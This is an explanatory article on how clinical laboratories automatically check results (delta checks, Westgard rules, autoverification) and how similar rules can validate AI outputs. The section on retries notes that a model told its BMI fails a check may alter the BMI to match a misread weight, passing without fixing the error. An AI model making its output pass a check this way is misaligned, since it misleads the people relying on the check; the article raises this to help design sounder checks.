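# Checking AI outputs for plausibility with methods from clinical laboratories

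## How clinical laboratories check a result before release

A plausibility check is an automated test of whether an output could be right, without knowing the right answer. Clinical laboratories, which measure substances in blood and other specimens to help doctors diagnose and treat patients, have run such checks by computer since the 1970s, mainly because they produce so many results. Titus (2022) reported in the trade magazine *CAP Today* that the core laboratory of the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, tests about 8,000 specimens a day and delivers about one result every second around the clock. That is too many for staff to read carefully, so software compares each result with a set of rules, releases those that pass and holds the rest for a person to review.

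Organisations that use AI systems face a similar difficulty. A language model can summarise records, extract figures from documents or draft answers faster than people can read its output. The correct output is usually unknown at the time, and a wrong one may look just like a right one. Laboratories have about fifty years of practice with this kind of problem. Whether one of their methods suits AI outputs depends on what it compares and which kinds of error the comparison can expose.

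### Where errors enter

A doctor orders a potassium measurement, a kidney test and a blood count for a hospital patient. A nurse identifies the patient, draws blood into two or three tubes and labels them. The nurse might put this patient's label on a tube of blood from the patient in the next bed, a mistake laboratories call "wrong blood in tube". The error is hard to find because nothing is wrong with the blood itself and the analyser measures it correctly, even though the result belongs to another patient.

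Contamination is another common fault at this stage. If the nurse draws blood from an arm with a running drip, the infusion fluid dilutes the specimen and adds its own salts or glucose. Tubes for blood counts contain EDTA, usually as a potassium salt, to stop clotting. A trace of it in the wrong tube raises the measured potassium. Rough handling can burst red cells (haemolysis), which also releases potassium. If too much time passes before the laboratory separates the cells from the liquid, the cells use up glucose.

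A laboratory result can be wrong because the analyser drew up a clot or an air bubble with the sample, a reagent deteriorated, or the calibration drifted so that every result came out somewhat high. Even a good measurement can be reported wrongly if someone types it into the wrong record or a data link corrupts it. Most laboratory mistakes occur before or after the measurement, and they can do harm. *When Numbers Lie*, a case report, describes a falsely low haemoglobin, caused by an error before measurement, that led doctors to intervene unnecessarily.

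### Checks on a single result

The simplest rule is the limit check, which holds any result outside a fixed range. Laboratories choose the range in very different ways. *National recommendations of the Working Group for Post-analytics*, Croatian guidance by Rimac, Vlašić Tanasković and colleagues (2025), allows, among other options, the reference interval (the range usual in healthy people), percentiles of the laboratory's own past results, the critical values at which a patient may need urgent treatment, and the full range the analyser can measure. A narrow range catches more errors than a wide one but also holds many correct results from sick people. With any range, a wrong result will pass if it falls among the ordinary values.

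The delta check covers part of that gap by comparing each result with the same patient's previous result and holding it if the two differ too much. According to *Use of Delta Checks in the Medical Laboratory* (Astles, Johnson and colleagues, 2023), the current guideline of the Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute, Nosanchuk and Gottman introduced the idea in 1974 to find misidentified specimens, and they compared the results by hand. A year later, Ladenson's *Patients as their own controls* described a computer version that followed every test in the chemistry laboratory of a 1,200-bed hospital. After 22 months of use, Ladenson concluded that misidentified specimens were a serious problem there and that other methods of quality control did not detect these errors.

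Laboratories express the difference in three main forms. Hong, Cho and colleagues (2020), in *Application and optimization of reference change values for Delta Checks*, give the cutoffs that their hospital in Korea applied to inpatients, and these show why more than one form is useful:

- The absolute form subtracts the old result from the new one. The hospital held a potassium result that had moved by more than 1.2 milliequivalents per litre in either direction.
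- The percentage form divides that difference by the old result. The hospital held a creatinine result (creatinine is a waste product that the kidneys clear) after a rise of more than 50% or a fall of more than about 36%.
- The rate form divides the change by the time between the two specimens. For uric acid the limits were a rise of 0.83 or a fall of 1.17 milligrams per decilitre per day. A rise of 2 overnight is therefore far outside the limit, while the same rise over four days comes to 0.5 a day and passes.

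Rimac and colleagues recommend absolute differences for substances that the body keeps within a narrow range, such as sodium and potassium, and percentage differences for enzymes, which can change severalfold in illness.

Bellvitge University Hospital in Barcelona has published a full set of percentage limits. Castro-Castro and Sánchez-Navarro (2021), in *Estimation of change limits (deltacheck) in clinical laboratory*, took the inpatient results of one year, paired each result with the same patient's previous one, and calculated

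change (%) = (current result − previous result) / previous result × 100.

The limits were the 5th and 95th percentiles of these changes. They were −19% and +22% for potassium, −4% and +4% for the average volume of a red blood cell, and −37% and +68% for glucose, which varies with meals and intravenous drips.

For example, if a patient's potassium rises from 4.0 to 5.2 millimoles per litre, the software holds the result because the 30% increase exceeds the upper limit of 22%. A 30% rise in glucose would have passed. If another patient's red cell volume rises from 90 to 95 femtolitres, the change is only 5.6%, but the software holds this result too because the limit is 4%. Both values are ordinary for an adult, and no sensible limit check would have flagged either.

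The two alerts point to different faults. Potassium can change for many reasons, including haemolysis, contamination from a drip or from EDTA, and kidney failure. Red cell volume barely changes within one person over a few days but differs considerably between people, so a jump suggests that the blood came from someone else. Laboratories measure this difference with the index of individuality, which is the variation within one person divided by the variation between people. Rimac and colleagues give 0.21 for red cell volume and 0.74 for potassium, and treat values below about 0.6 as promising for finding mix-ups. A low index does not guarantee that a test will catch them. At Bellvitge, the limits for red cell volume flagged only four of twelve mislabelled specimens, presumably because two patients can easily have red cells of about the same size.

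Setting any of these limits takes a good deal of judgement. Percentile limits like Bellvitge's are designed to flag about one in ten ordinary changes in each quantity, and Castro-Castro and Sánchez-Navarro state that they chose the 10% arbitrarily, taking into account how many staff were available to review held results. Other laboratories derive limits from published figures on biological variation, using a formula best explained with the probability theory. The potassium change from 4.0 to 5.2 fails at Bellvitge, but it exactly equals the Korean hospital's absolute limit of 1.2, so a rule that holds only larger differences would release it there.

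A delta check also needs a previous result from the same patient. Only 55% of the potassium results at Bellvitge had one, although these were inpatients and the search went back up to a year. An old result doesn't help much, because the longer the interval, the more likely it is that the patient has really changed. Rimac and colleagues suggest a window of two to five days for routine chemistry in hospitals.

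A cross-check compares related values within one output, so it needs no earlier results. Some of the relations follow from logic. Albumin cannot exceed total protein, because it is one of the proteins in blood, and direct bilirubin cannot exceed total bilirubin, of which it is a part. When measured albumin did exceed total protein at the University of Iowa, the cause was usually a short sample or a bubble that the analyser had failed to detect, according to Krasowski, Davis and colleagues (2014), in *Autoverification in a core clinical chemistry laboratory at an academic medical center*.

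Other cross-checks rely on relations in physiology or chemistry that are only probable. *The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time* (Çinpolat, 2026) lists those used at a Turkish university hospital. One rule holds the results when two thyroid measurements that normally move in opposite directions are both high or both low. Another holds a potassium result above 7 if calcium, magnesium or the enzyme alkaline phosphatase is low in the same specimen. EDTA produces this pattern because the additive brings potassium with it and binds calcium and magnesium. A third rule checks for low glucose together with high potassium and no sign of haemolysis, which suggests that the tube stood too long. A patient could in principle have any of these combinations, and laboratories set different limits. The Turkish hospital holds results when the ratio of the liver enzymes AST to ALT is above 1, whereas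 the Croatian guidance sets the limit at 4.

### Checks on the measuring process

The rules so far apply to one patient's results. Laboratories also test the analyser itself by regularly measuring control samples, which are materials with a known value. Staff first measure the material many times to establish its mean and standard deviation (the usual size of the scatter around the mean). They then plot each new control value on a Levey-Jennings chart, which has time on the horizontal axis and horizontal lines at the mean and at one, two and three standard deviations above and below it. *Internal Quality Controls in the Medical Laboratory*, a review of the basic principles, shows a typical chart with a dot for every working day over four weeks.

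The laboratory still needs a limit for how far a dot on the chart can be from the mean before it stops reporting results. A limit of two standard deviations rejects too many good runs (a run is a batch of measurements that the laboratory accepts or rejects together). The clinical chemist James Westgard explains in *"Westgard Rules" and Multirules* that, when the analyser is working normally, this limit rejects about 9% of runs with two control measurements and almost 18% of runs with four. A limit of three standard deviations reduces false rejections to around 1%, but may miss medically important errors. Westgard began to work on the problem during a sabbatical in Uppsala in 1976–77, and in 1981 he and three colleagues published a procedure that combines several rules, which laboratories call the Westgard rules.

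| Rule | Condition | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1-2s | One control value lies more than 2 standard deviations from the mean | Warning only: staff go through the other rules |
| 1-3s | One value lies more than 3 standard deviations from the mean | Reject the run; usually random error |
| 2-2s | Two consecutive values lie more than 2 standard deviations from the mean on the same side | Reject; usually systematic error |
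| R-4s | Within a single run, one value lies above +2 and another below −2 standard deviations | Reject; usually random error |
| 4-1s | Four consecutive values lie more than 1 standard deviation from the mean on the same side | Reject; usually systematic error |
| 10x | Ten consecutive values lie on the same side of the mean | Reject; usually systematic error |

Random error adds extra scatter in either direction and can come from something like an occasional air bubble. Systematic error, such as that caused by a wrong calibration, shifts all results in the same direction. It often first appears as a run of values that are each slightly off, so three of the rules count consecutive values on one side of the mean.

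For example, a cholesterol control might have a mean of 200 milligrams per decilitre and a standard deviation of 4. A laboratory measures it once in each of three successive runs and gets 204.8, 209.2 and 208.4, or +1.2, +2.3 and +2.1 standard deviations. The first value is within two standard deviations, so the laboratory releases the patients' results. The second breaks the 1-2s warning rule, so staff check the other rules. The value is less than three standard deviations from the mean, and the one before it was only +1.2, so it does not break 2-2s. R-4s needs a second control value from the same run, and there are too few values for 4-1s or 10x. The laboratory therefore accepts the run. The third value also breaks 1-2s, and because it is the second in a row above +2, it breaks 2-2s as well. The laboratory rejects the run, although +2.1 is a smaller deviation than the +2.3 it accepted before.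 The likely cause is a systematic error that raises results by about 4 or 5%.

Patients' results from the second run have already gone out and may also be too high. *Recommendations for the application and follow-up of quality controls in medical laboratories* lists estimating the error in results already released among the purposes of the rules, along with detecting the fault and stopping further reports.

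Most laboratories measure at least two control materials, one high and one low, and have to decide whether "consecutive" values means values within one material or across both. Small differences in such instructions change the outcome. In *QC – The Multirule Interpretation*, Westgard works through a month of control values that includes two successive runs in which all four values are more than one standard deviation above the mean, but neither value in the second run is more than two above it. Staff who apply the other rules only after a 1-2s warning, which requires a value more than two standard deviations from the mean, would accept the second run, while a computer that applies every rule each time would reject it. After a rejection, staff find and correct the cause, measure the controls again and repeat the patients' specimens. They must not count control values from before the repair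 when they apply the rules again.

New guidance from the International Federation of Clinical Chemistry and Laboratory Medicine still supports the rules, as Westgard (2025) notes in the commentary *2025 IFCC Recommendations for IQC*. Westgard, who has an obvious interest in the matter, also mentions proposals to abolish the rules. But control samples have limits that no rule can fix. The control material comes from a vial in the laboratory, so a perfect control value does not show that the nurse labelled the right tube. Staff measure controls only now and then, and a fault that begins between two measurements can affect every patient tested before the next one. Control material may also react differently from real blood in the analyser, as *Moving average procedures as an additional tool for real-time analytical quality control* describes.

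Some laboratories use patients' results as a continuous control. They calculate a moving average, the mean of the most recent results for a given test, and update it whenever a new result arrives. Individual patients differ, but the average of many is usually stable, so a drift suggests that the analyser has changed. *Optimizing moving average control procedures for small-volume laboratories* describes several versions, including one that gives recent results more weight than older ones. *Moving percentage of failed delta checks* (Yilmaz, Sen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to delta checks. If one patient's creatinine jumps between tests, the patient is probably ill or the sample mislabelled, but if it jumps in one patient after another, the analyser may be at fault.

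### Releasing and holding results

Autoverification combines these checks. Software releases laboratory results that pass every rule and holds the rest for a person to review. At the Turkish hospital that Çinpolat describes, the software checks that the control samples satisfy the Westgard rules, that the analyser has raised no error message, and that haemolysis or cloudiness in the specimen is below the threshold for that test. It also applies the limit check, the delta check against any result from the past 90 days, and the cross-checks. All rules run at once, and a result that breaks any of them goes to a specialist with the name of the rule it broke. If staff repeat a held test, the new result also goes to the specialist, even if it would have passed.

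The share of results released automatically depends mostly on how strict the rules are. The Turkish system released 71% of individual results, but only 21% of tubes had every result released automatically. A large gap is expected, because if each result independently had a 71% chance of passing, a tube with five tests would clear completely only 18% of the time. Krasowski and colleagues report that the share of results released automatically at Iowa rose from 40% to 99.5% over 13 years. Most of the Turkish laboratory's limits lie just outside the reference interval, so many sick patients' results exceed them, and this was the most common reason for a hold. By contrast, the Iowa rules include limits for "absurd" (physiologically improbable) values, and the software there releases most critical values without review. A high release rate therefore doesn't show by itself that a laboratory has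 better results or worse checks.

A hold prompts staff to look more closely at a result. According to Hong and colleagues, after a delta alert staff consider whether someone has mixed up two specimens, look at the control data, check the tube's volume and condition, and read the patient's record. They may repeat the measurement or ask the ward for fresh blood, and they release the result if it turns out to be real. A hold can apply to just one test from a tube. When potassium fails for haemolysis at the Mayo Clinic, the software releases the other results and the laboratory requests a new specimen for potassium alone. Some laboratories also hold critical values that nobody suspects of being wrong, because a person has to telephone the doctor. In the conference talk that Titus reports, Darci Block, who co-directs the Mayo laboratory, said that it generally holds results where a technologist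 can add something, and that "just holding things to hold" is unhelpful and may only delay them.

Rules can also stop working without anyone noticing. When the Mayo laboratory replaced an instrument, the release software did not recognise the new instrument's message for haemolysis, which differed from the old one's. For three tests, haemolysed specimens no longer triggered a hold, until a technologist noticed that one had gone through when it should have been held. Tests with simulated results had not exposed the fault. Block thought that more trials with real specimens, from the order to the report, would have exposed it.

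An alert is useful only if people act on it. *Beyond the Numbers* (Berihun, Jaleta and colleagues, 2026) describes a case at a university hospital in Dallas, where a cluster of delta alerts for magnesium led a technologist to suspend testing on one analyser. Another operator, unaware of the problem, restarted it, and the laboratory went on reporting wrong results. Waste fluid containing magnesium had backed up into the station that washes a reagent probe, and a broken part had left the measuring cells wet between tests. The analyser's sensors raised no alarm for either fault. When the laboratory repeated 93 specimens on another instrument, it found that 59 of the original results were too high by more than the permitted 15%, the worst by 147%. None of the wrong results changed a patient's treatment.

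### How to describe the performance of a check

Three figures describe how well a check works. The detection rate, or sensitivity, is the share of wrong results that the check flags. The false alarm rate is the share of correct results that it flags. For control samples, Westgard recommends a procedure that detects at least 90% of medically important errors and rejects no more than 5% of good runs. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged results that are wrong. It can be low even when the other two figures are good, because wrong results are rare. Several studies cited by Astles and colleagues found that most delta alerts come from real changes in patients. Some papers use these terms differently. Hong and colleagues, for instance, use "detection rate" for the share of all results that a rule flags, which is closer to a measure of workload.

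A laboratory can work out the positive predictive value from its own records, since staff investigate held results and can note what they find. The detection rate is much harder to measure. An error that passes every rule goes out as a normal result, and unless a doctor queries it, nobody records it as an error. This problem affects the trial of the Bellvitge limits. Castro-Castro and Sánchez-Navarro applied them to 43 faulty reports, 31 from drip contamination and 12 from mislabelling, and every report broke the limit for at least one quantity. But the 43 came from errors that the laboratory's existing plausibility checks had already caught, and nobody knows how many others went undetected in the same months.

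## Comparable rules for AI outputs

Most laboratory rules have a counterpart for AI outputs, at least where the output contains numbers, dates or categories. AI systems can also use a source check, which compares an output with the document or record it should reflect. Laboratories seldom can, because their source is a tube of blood, which they can consult again only by repeating the measurement. A letter stays unchanged after a model copies figures from it, so software can compare the copied figures with the original.

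| In the laboratory | For an AI output | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Limit check | Test of format, permitted values and range | An adult's weight must be a number between 30 and 300 kg |
| Delta check | Comparison with the last output for the same case, or with the previous video frame | A car should not vanish for one frame and then return |
| Cross-check | Test of arithmetic, units, dates or physical law within one output | The lines of an invoice must add up to the subtotal |
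| Seldom possible | Source check | The amount must appear in the invoice, next to the word "Total" |
| Repeat measurement | Agreement check | Two models read the same letter and give the same weight |
| Control sample | Fixed test case | A letter with known contents goes through the system every day |
| Autoverification | Release of outputs that pass every rule | A person sees only the outputs that fail |

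### Rules for values taken from documents

Data extraction most closely resembles laboratory work. A language model reads a document and fills in named fields, each with a type and usually a sensible range. *PARSE* (2025), an extraction method, checks among other things that every required field is present and that each value fits the permitted pattern, length, date format or list of options. Such rules can reject a date with 13 as the month, but they can't detect an incorrect date that is still valid.

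Some limits come from physics. *An autonomous living database for perovskite photovoltaics* (Shabih, Näsström and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses a language model to collect data on a type of solar cell from new research papers. The model can fill in only the fields of a fixed form. Software then converts every quantity to standard units and flags any with the wrong dimension, such as a current where a voltage belongs. It also rejects devices whose efficiency exceeds the Shockley-Queisser limit, the theoretical maximum for a cell with one light-absorbing layer. That limit is about 33% at best, so the check would catch an efficiency of 21% misread as 41%, but not one misread as 12%. The team tested several models against human-checked data on 101 cells. The one they chose, Claude Sonnet 4, got more than 90% of its values right in every category of field, but they measured this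 before the filters ran, so the figure doesn't show how many errors the physical rules remove.

Cross-checks need values that constrain each other, and tables in clinical-trial reports contain many of them. *Bridging Probabilistic LLMs and Deterministic Statistical Validation* (2026) describes software that recomputes the percentage in each n (%) cell as 100n/N, where N is the group size, and compares it with the printed one. A cell that reads 12 (24%) in a group of 48 fails, because 12 of 48 is 25%. The software also compares group sizes and event counts between related tables, and compares outputs with their earlier versions, which is in effect a delta check. For invoices, *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) adds rules for dates as well as sums, requiring the invoice date to come before the due date.

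The formula behind a rule can be wrong. *From correct arithmetic to clinical safety* (Ahmed, 2026) reports such a fault in Ahmed's prototype fluid calculator for children with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. The calculator subtracts any fluid already given from the amount still to replace, but as Ahmed reads the British guideline, fluid given to treat shock should not be subtracted. For a 20 kg child who has lost 1,000 ml and received 400 ml for shock, the calculator returns 600 ml, 40% less than the guideline's 1,000 ml. The calculator's tests could not expose the fault because they were based on the same misreading. Ahmed found it by comparing the whole guideline with the program's logic.

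A source check can be simple. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* describes a procedure in which software searches the document for the extracted value as an exact string or, if the formatting differs, a similar one. The software also searches near an expected label such as "Amount Due:", because a figure can appear in the document and still be the wrong one. For example, an invoice for 250 euros payable within 30 days contains the number 30, but 30 is not the amount due.

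Another language model could make the comparison instead. *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review* (2025) tested this by planting errors in data that people had extracted for a literature review. The model caught one of ten wrong publication dates. It missed swapped columns and swapped rows, which together put wrong data in 40 cells, and it cited page numbers to support those entries. Models have improved much since then, but a string search for a date takes almost no computing time and would not have made these mistakes. In the clinical-trial system, a language model may propose points for review, but only fixed code or a person decides whether an output is wrong.

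### A chain of rules and a worked example

A working system can apply the rules in this order:

1. Parse the output into named fields, and reject it if a field is missing or has the wrong type.
2. Test each value against its permitted range.
3. Cross-check related values within the output.
4. Find each value in the source document, beside the right label.
5. Compare the values with the last accepted ones for the same case.
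6. Release the output if it passes every step. Otherwise, return it to the model for another try or hold it for a person.

Steps 1 to 3 need only the output, so they are fast and always possible, while steps 4 and 5 need access to other records. The chain can stop at the first failure, which saves time. The Turkish hospital instead runs all its rules at once, so a reviewer can see the whole pattern of broken rules. In a laboratory, this pattern often points to the cause, as when EDTA contamination raises potassium and lowers calcium.

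Suppose a clinic uses a model to read height, weight and body mass index (BMI, weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) from referral letters. One letter gives a height of 1.70 m, a weight of 68 kg and a BMI of 23.5. The clinic last recorded this patient's weight as 67 kg.

| Model's output | Range | Arithmetic | Letter | Last weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 68 kg, BMI 23.5 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass (+1%) |
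| 86 kg, BMI 23.5 | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail (+28%) |
| 86 kg, BMI 29.8 | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail (+28%) |

If the model misreads the weight as 86 but copies the BMI from the letter, recalculating the BMI exposes the error, because 86 divided by 1.70² is 29.8, which differs from the copied value. If the model instead calculates the BMI from the wrong weight, the three values agree, and a checker can find the error only by comparing the weight with the letter or the last recorded weight. The range rule misses the error in both cases because 86 kg is an ordinary weight for an adult.

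Depending on their details, these rules can also pass wrong values or flag correct ones. Rounding the height and weight can by itself put the true BMI anywhere from 23.2 to 23.8, so the arithmetic rule needs a tolerance of about 0.4. With that tolerance, a weight misread as 69 would pass. A plain search of the letter for "86" would find a match if the letter also gave a blood pressure of 132/86. If the mistake happened when software converted a scanned letter to text, the text contains the wrong weight too, and the check has to use the scanned image. A patient can really gain 28% over several years, so the history rule should take account of the date of the last weight.

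A retry can hide an error instead of correcting it. If the software tells the model that the BMI doesn't match the weight, the model may correct the weight, but it may also change the BMI to 29.8, which would pass the arithmetic check too. *PARSE* sends the model details of each failed check and lets it try again. Its rules include a search for each value in the source text, which gives some protection against this problem. The Turkish hospital avoids the problem by sending every repeated test to the specialist.

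### Rules for video and sensor data

Delta checks suit video particularly well, because the previous value is only a fraction of a second old. Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020), in *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, proposed writing such rules as short functions, which they called model assertions. Each function takes a model's recent inputs and outputs and returns a score for how serious the apparent error is, with zero for no objection. They tried rules that raise an alert when:

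- a vehicle disappears from the model's detections and soon reappears (flicker);
- three detected vehicles overlap heavily;
- a car's laser scanner and its camera disagree about where other vehicles are;
- the diagnosis from a heart recording switches from one rhythm to another and back within 30 seconds, since European guidelines require at least 30 seconds of signal before a doctor diagnoses atrial fibrillation.

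Each rule took at most 60 lines of code. For each one, the team inspected 50 randomly chosen flagged cases and found that the model's output was wrong in 88% to 100% of them. This positive predictive value is much higher than laboratories get from delta checks, because a patient's potassium can change by 30% overnight, while a car cannot vanish for a tenth of a second. Some of the errors had confidence scores as high as the 94th percentile, so a system that held only low-confidence outputs would have released them.

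These figures cover only flagged cases, so they don't show how many errors the rules missed. For example, a car that the model misses in every frame doesn't flicker, so a rule that looks for flickering won't catch the error. When an error triggered a rule, the software could sometimes propose a repair, such as filling in a missing car from the frames before and after. Retraining on repaired outputs raised the video model's accuracy score from 34.4 to 49.9 out of 100, without any new labels from people. Laboratories have no equivalent, because they can't safely fill in a patient's potassium result from those of the day before and the day after.

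### Physical rules for predicted molecules

Drug designers use AI models to predict how a small molecule, the ligand, fits into a protein. They call the predicted position and shape a pose, and by convention they count it as accurate if its atoms lie within about 2 ångströms of where experiments put them (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). Buttenschoen, Morris and Deane (2023), in *PoseBusters*, found that many poses that met this standard were physically impossible. Their software tests, among other things, whether:

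- bond lengths and angles lie between 75% of the lower and 125% of the upper bound that chemistry suggests;
- aromatic rings are flat to within 0.25 ångströms;
- atoms of the ligand and protein keep at least 75% of the distance at which they would normally touch;
- the ligand's energy is at most 100 times the average for 50 computed shapes of the same molecule.

The software also checks that the ligand has the same formula, bonds and handedness as the molecule the user supplied.

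These tests changed the ranking of the methods. On a standard set of 85 complexes, the AI method DiffDock placed 72% of ligands accurately and the conventional program Gold placed 67%. When the team counted only poses that also passed every test, DiffDock fell to 47% and Gold to 64%. TankBind, another AI method, fell from 59% to 5.9%, and often got the ligand's handedness wrong. AI methods have since improved. *PoseX* (2025), a benchmark that applies the same tests, reports that they now beat physics-based methods at cross-docking, the harder task of fitting a ligand into a protein structure determined with a different ligand.

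The limits are deliberately loose. For the energy test, earlier researchers used a ratio of 7, which about 95% of known structures meet. Buttenschoen and colleagues chose 100, which rejects only one real structure in each of their two test sets. Bellvitge's delta limits, by comparison, flag about one ordinary change in ten. Loose limits make sense when a user intends to discard whatever fails, but they let more wrong poses through. They also still reject some accurate poses. *Few-step Cofolding with All-Atom Flow Maps* (2026) reports accurate poses that fail the distance and overlap tests because the ligand coordinates with an ion, which brings the atoms closer than the tests allow.

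Later work shows that a pass needs careful interpretation. In *Blending experimental electron density information to protein-ligand interaction* (2026), every pose automatically passed six of the software's 22 tests, because those six concern water and cofactors (helper molecules) and the input contained neither. A test with nothing to compare should count as not done, just as a potassium result with no earlier result has not passed a delta check. The source of the outputs also matters. In *PMO-Dock* (2026), 55.7% of 1,335 top-scoring molecules from computer design methods passed every test, compared with 77.3% of 308 known ligands placed by the same docking program. Some of the designed molecules may have scored highly because of impossible poses.

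A pose can satisfy the laws of physics and still be in the wrong place. *Inference-Time Projection for Physically Valid Biomolecular Diffusion Models* (Qurat-ul-ain, Teh and colleagues, 2026) points out that software can verify physical validity without knowing the correct structure, but can't verify accuracy that way. The study added a step to two prediction models that pushes clashing atoms apart and repairs distorted ligands during the last 40 of 200 rounds of calculation. On 164 complexes, taking the best of five attempts, the share of valid structures from the model Boltz-2 rose from 50% to 100%, but the share of ligands within 2 ångströms of the right position stayed at 62.1%. The repaired structures are more useful to chemists, but because they all pass, the validity check no longer helps identify the accurate ones. Agreement between repeated predictions still can. *Structural Agreement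 Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding* (Broster, Popovic and colleagues, 2026) reports that, among poses that had passed PoseBusters, 96.1% were correct in the tenth of cases with the most agreement and 5.8% in the tenth with the least.

### A dosing system with a checking layer

Researchers have measured a detection rate for Tucuxi-CDSS, a program that recommends drug doses based on the drug's concentration in a patient's blood. According to *System Architecture and Operational Principles for a Configurable Clinical Decision Support System* (Rigamonti, Pétermann and colleagues, 2026), the program relies on a statistical model of how the body absorbs and clears a drug. It does not use a language model. Most of its rules check the statistical model's input data, because a wrong input can produce a harmful recommendation.

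The rules compare details such as age and weight with the range for which the model is valid, and each range has a soft and a hard limit. If a model is valid up to the age of 80, for example, the soft limit might be 82, above which the program adds a warning to its report. The hard limit might be 110, above which it gives an error because someone has probably mistyped the age. The dose must be one that the drug file allows. The blood sample must have been taken after treatment began and no more than five half-lives after the last dose (a half-life is the time in which the concentration falls by half). The program also compares the measured concentration with the range that the model predicts for a typical patient. It gives a warning if the concentration is outside the 10th to 90th percentiles and a stronger one if it is outside the 1st to 99th.

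Pétermann, Rigamonti and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and Performance Evaluation of a Clinical Decision Support System for Imatinib*, tested a decision support program on 60 simulated patients taking imatinib, a cancer drug. The data for 36 of the patients contained a planted error, such as dates in the wrong order or a wrongly copied dose. The program detected 53% of the errors and raised false alarms on 17% of the cases without errors. A human expert detected 45% of the errors, or 50% excluding six cases that only the program could interpret, and raised no false alarms. Of the cases that the program flagged, 83% contained an error, but this figure would be lower if errors were rarer in the test set.

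The program's advice raised the number of patients in the target range from 13 to 33 of the 60, while the expert's raised it to 22. The program's advice also moved four patients out of the range, and the expert's moved none. (Pétermann and colleagues count five such cases for the program and one for the expert, because they include a patient who drifted out of range in both groups without a dose change.) Rigamonti and colleagues attribute all four cases to wrong inputs that had passed the checks. This fits three of them: a rounded sampling time, a sample with the wrong timing label, and a sample taken too early in the treatment. The fourth patient's sample was taken soon after a dose, but the data recorded this correctly. The companion study counts such samples as valid for the program, so the model can give harmful advice even on sound data.

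The detection rate was low largely because of the concentration rule. People differ so much in how they process imatinib that a wrong value often lies within the typical range. Pétermann and colleagues note that narrowing the range to the 20th to 80th percentiles would catch more errors but also flag more patients whose values are unusual but correct. In this test, the program had only one sample per patient and no history. A patient's own earlier concentrations would probably have given it a narrower range, which is how a delta check improves on a limit check in the laboratory.

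### Where the comparison breaks down

Free text is harder to check than the numbers, categories and coordinates in the examples so far. Repeated potassium measurements scatter around a mean, so a laboratory can set limits in standard deviations, but a summary of a patient's history has no standard deviation. Software can measure the summary's length or count the drugs it mentions, but neither is a good guide to whether the summary is true. Software can also pick out the doses, dates and names and check those, although this leaves the rest of the text unchecked.

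Many outputs also have no earlier value to compare with. Laboratories have the same problem with new patients, and chatbot users often ask about something for the first time. If an earlier output exists, it may contain the same error. For example, if a model misreads a clinic's form in the same way every month, its outputs will be consistent even though they are wrong.

The outputs of a general language model have no fixed normal range. A potassium analyser measures only potassium, whereas a language model might extract a newborn baby's weight from one letter and a horse's from the next. Somebody therefore has to write limits for each task and revise them when the task changes.

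Errors also arise differently in analysers and language models. An analyser measures albumin and total protein in separate reactions, so a bubble that spoils one measurement leaves the other intact, and the two results contradict each other. A language model writes values one after another, and each can depend on those before it, so it can give a wrong weight and then a BMI that matches it. This makes cross-checks weaker for values that the model calculates than for values that it copies. It is therefore safer to have the model copy every figure from the document and leave the arithmetic to the checking software.

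### Plausibility checks and complete checks

An output that fails any of these rules may be wrong, but passing them all does not prove it right. Some outputs can be checked conclusively. If a model gives two factors of a large number, anyone can multiply them and compare the product with the original number. A proof checker such as Lean verifies that every step of a proof written in a formal language follows from the axioms and earlier steps. If it accepts the proof, the theorem is true as stated, however the model arrived at it.

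A person still has to judge whether the formal statement expresses what people meant. The same problem occurs in engineering. *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (2026) describes how a solver tests data for the European Train Control System, a railway signalling standard, against formal rules and returns counterexamples where the data break them. The solver can't check whether the rules are right, so an engineer other than its author reviews each rule. The paper proposes extending this review to rules written by a language model. Such a review might have caught the error in Ahmed's calculator.

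Most AI outputs about the world cannot be checked completely. A formal proof cannot establish, for example, that a patient weighs 68 kg. Someone has to check the letter that gives the weight or, if the letter may be wrong, weigh the patient.

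## What probability theory says a check can and cannot catch

Anyone who knows how much correct values vary and what the errors look like can calculate in advance what share of wrong outputs a plausibility check will catch and how many false alarms it will raise. They can use the same mathematics to identify errors that a check will miss however often it runs.

### Limits for the change between two results

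Two potassium results from the same healthy person differ slightly even if nobody has made a mistake. The analyser adds some random scatter, and the person's potassium also moves a little from day to day. Laboratories express both as a standard deviation in percent of the mean. Because the two sources are independent, their squares add up. A delta check compares two results that each have this scatter, which multiplies the standard deviation of the difference by √2. If the differences follow a normal distribution, 95% of them lie within 1.96 standard deviations of zero. Together these steps give the reference change value, the largest change that chance alone would usually produce:

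reference change value = 1.96 × √2 × √(analytical variation² + within-person variation²).

For potassium, Hong and colleagues use an analytical variation of 1.40% and a within-person variation of 4.60%. The last square root is then 4.81%, and the limit is 13.3%. The limit is 3.35% for sodium, which the body regulates tightly, and 56% for the liver enzyme ALT. A laboratory that wants fewer alerts can replace 1.96 with 2.58, which covers 99% of chance differences and raises the potassium limit to about 17.5%.

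In theory, the 95% limits flag 5% of pairs of results from the same stable patient. When Hong and colleagues applied them to their inpatients, they flagged 18% of potassium pairs and 46% of glucose pairs. Even the 99% limits flagged 9% and 35%. The arithmetic is sound, but it uses published figures for within-person variation in people whose condition is stable, while hospital patients fall ill, recover and receive drips. The team tried ignoring pairs in which both results lay within the reference interval, which cut the potassium alerts from 9.3% to 5.2%. However, a mix-up between two patients with normal potassium can then never raise an alert.

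The formula sets the false alarm rate but not the share of errors the limit will catch. For mix-ups, that share depends on the index of individuality, the ratio of within-person to between-person variation. Suppose that each person's results have a standard deviation of 1 and people's averages have a standard deviation of 2, so the index is 0.5. A limit with 5% false alarms is then 1.96 × √2, or 2.77. If someone swaps two tubes at random, the difference between the old result and the new one has a variance of 1 + 1 + 4 + 4 = 10 and a standard deviation of 3.16, so the limit catches about 38% of swaps. If people's averages have a standard deviation of only 0.67, it catches about 10% of swaps, which is hardly better than the 5% of correct results it flags.

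| Index of individuality | Random swaps caught, at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|
| 0.21 (red cell volume) | 69% |
| 0.5 | 38% |
| 0.74 (potassium) | 24% |
| 1.5 | 10% |

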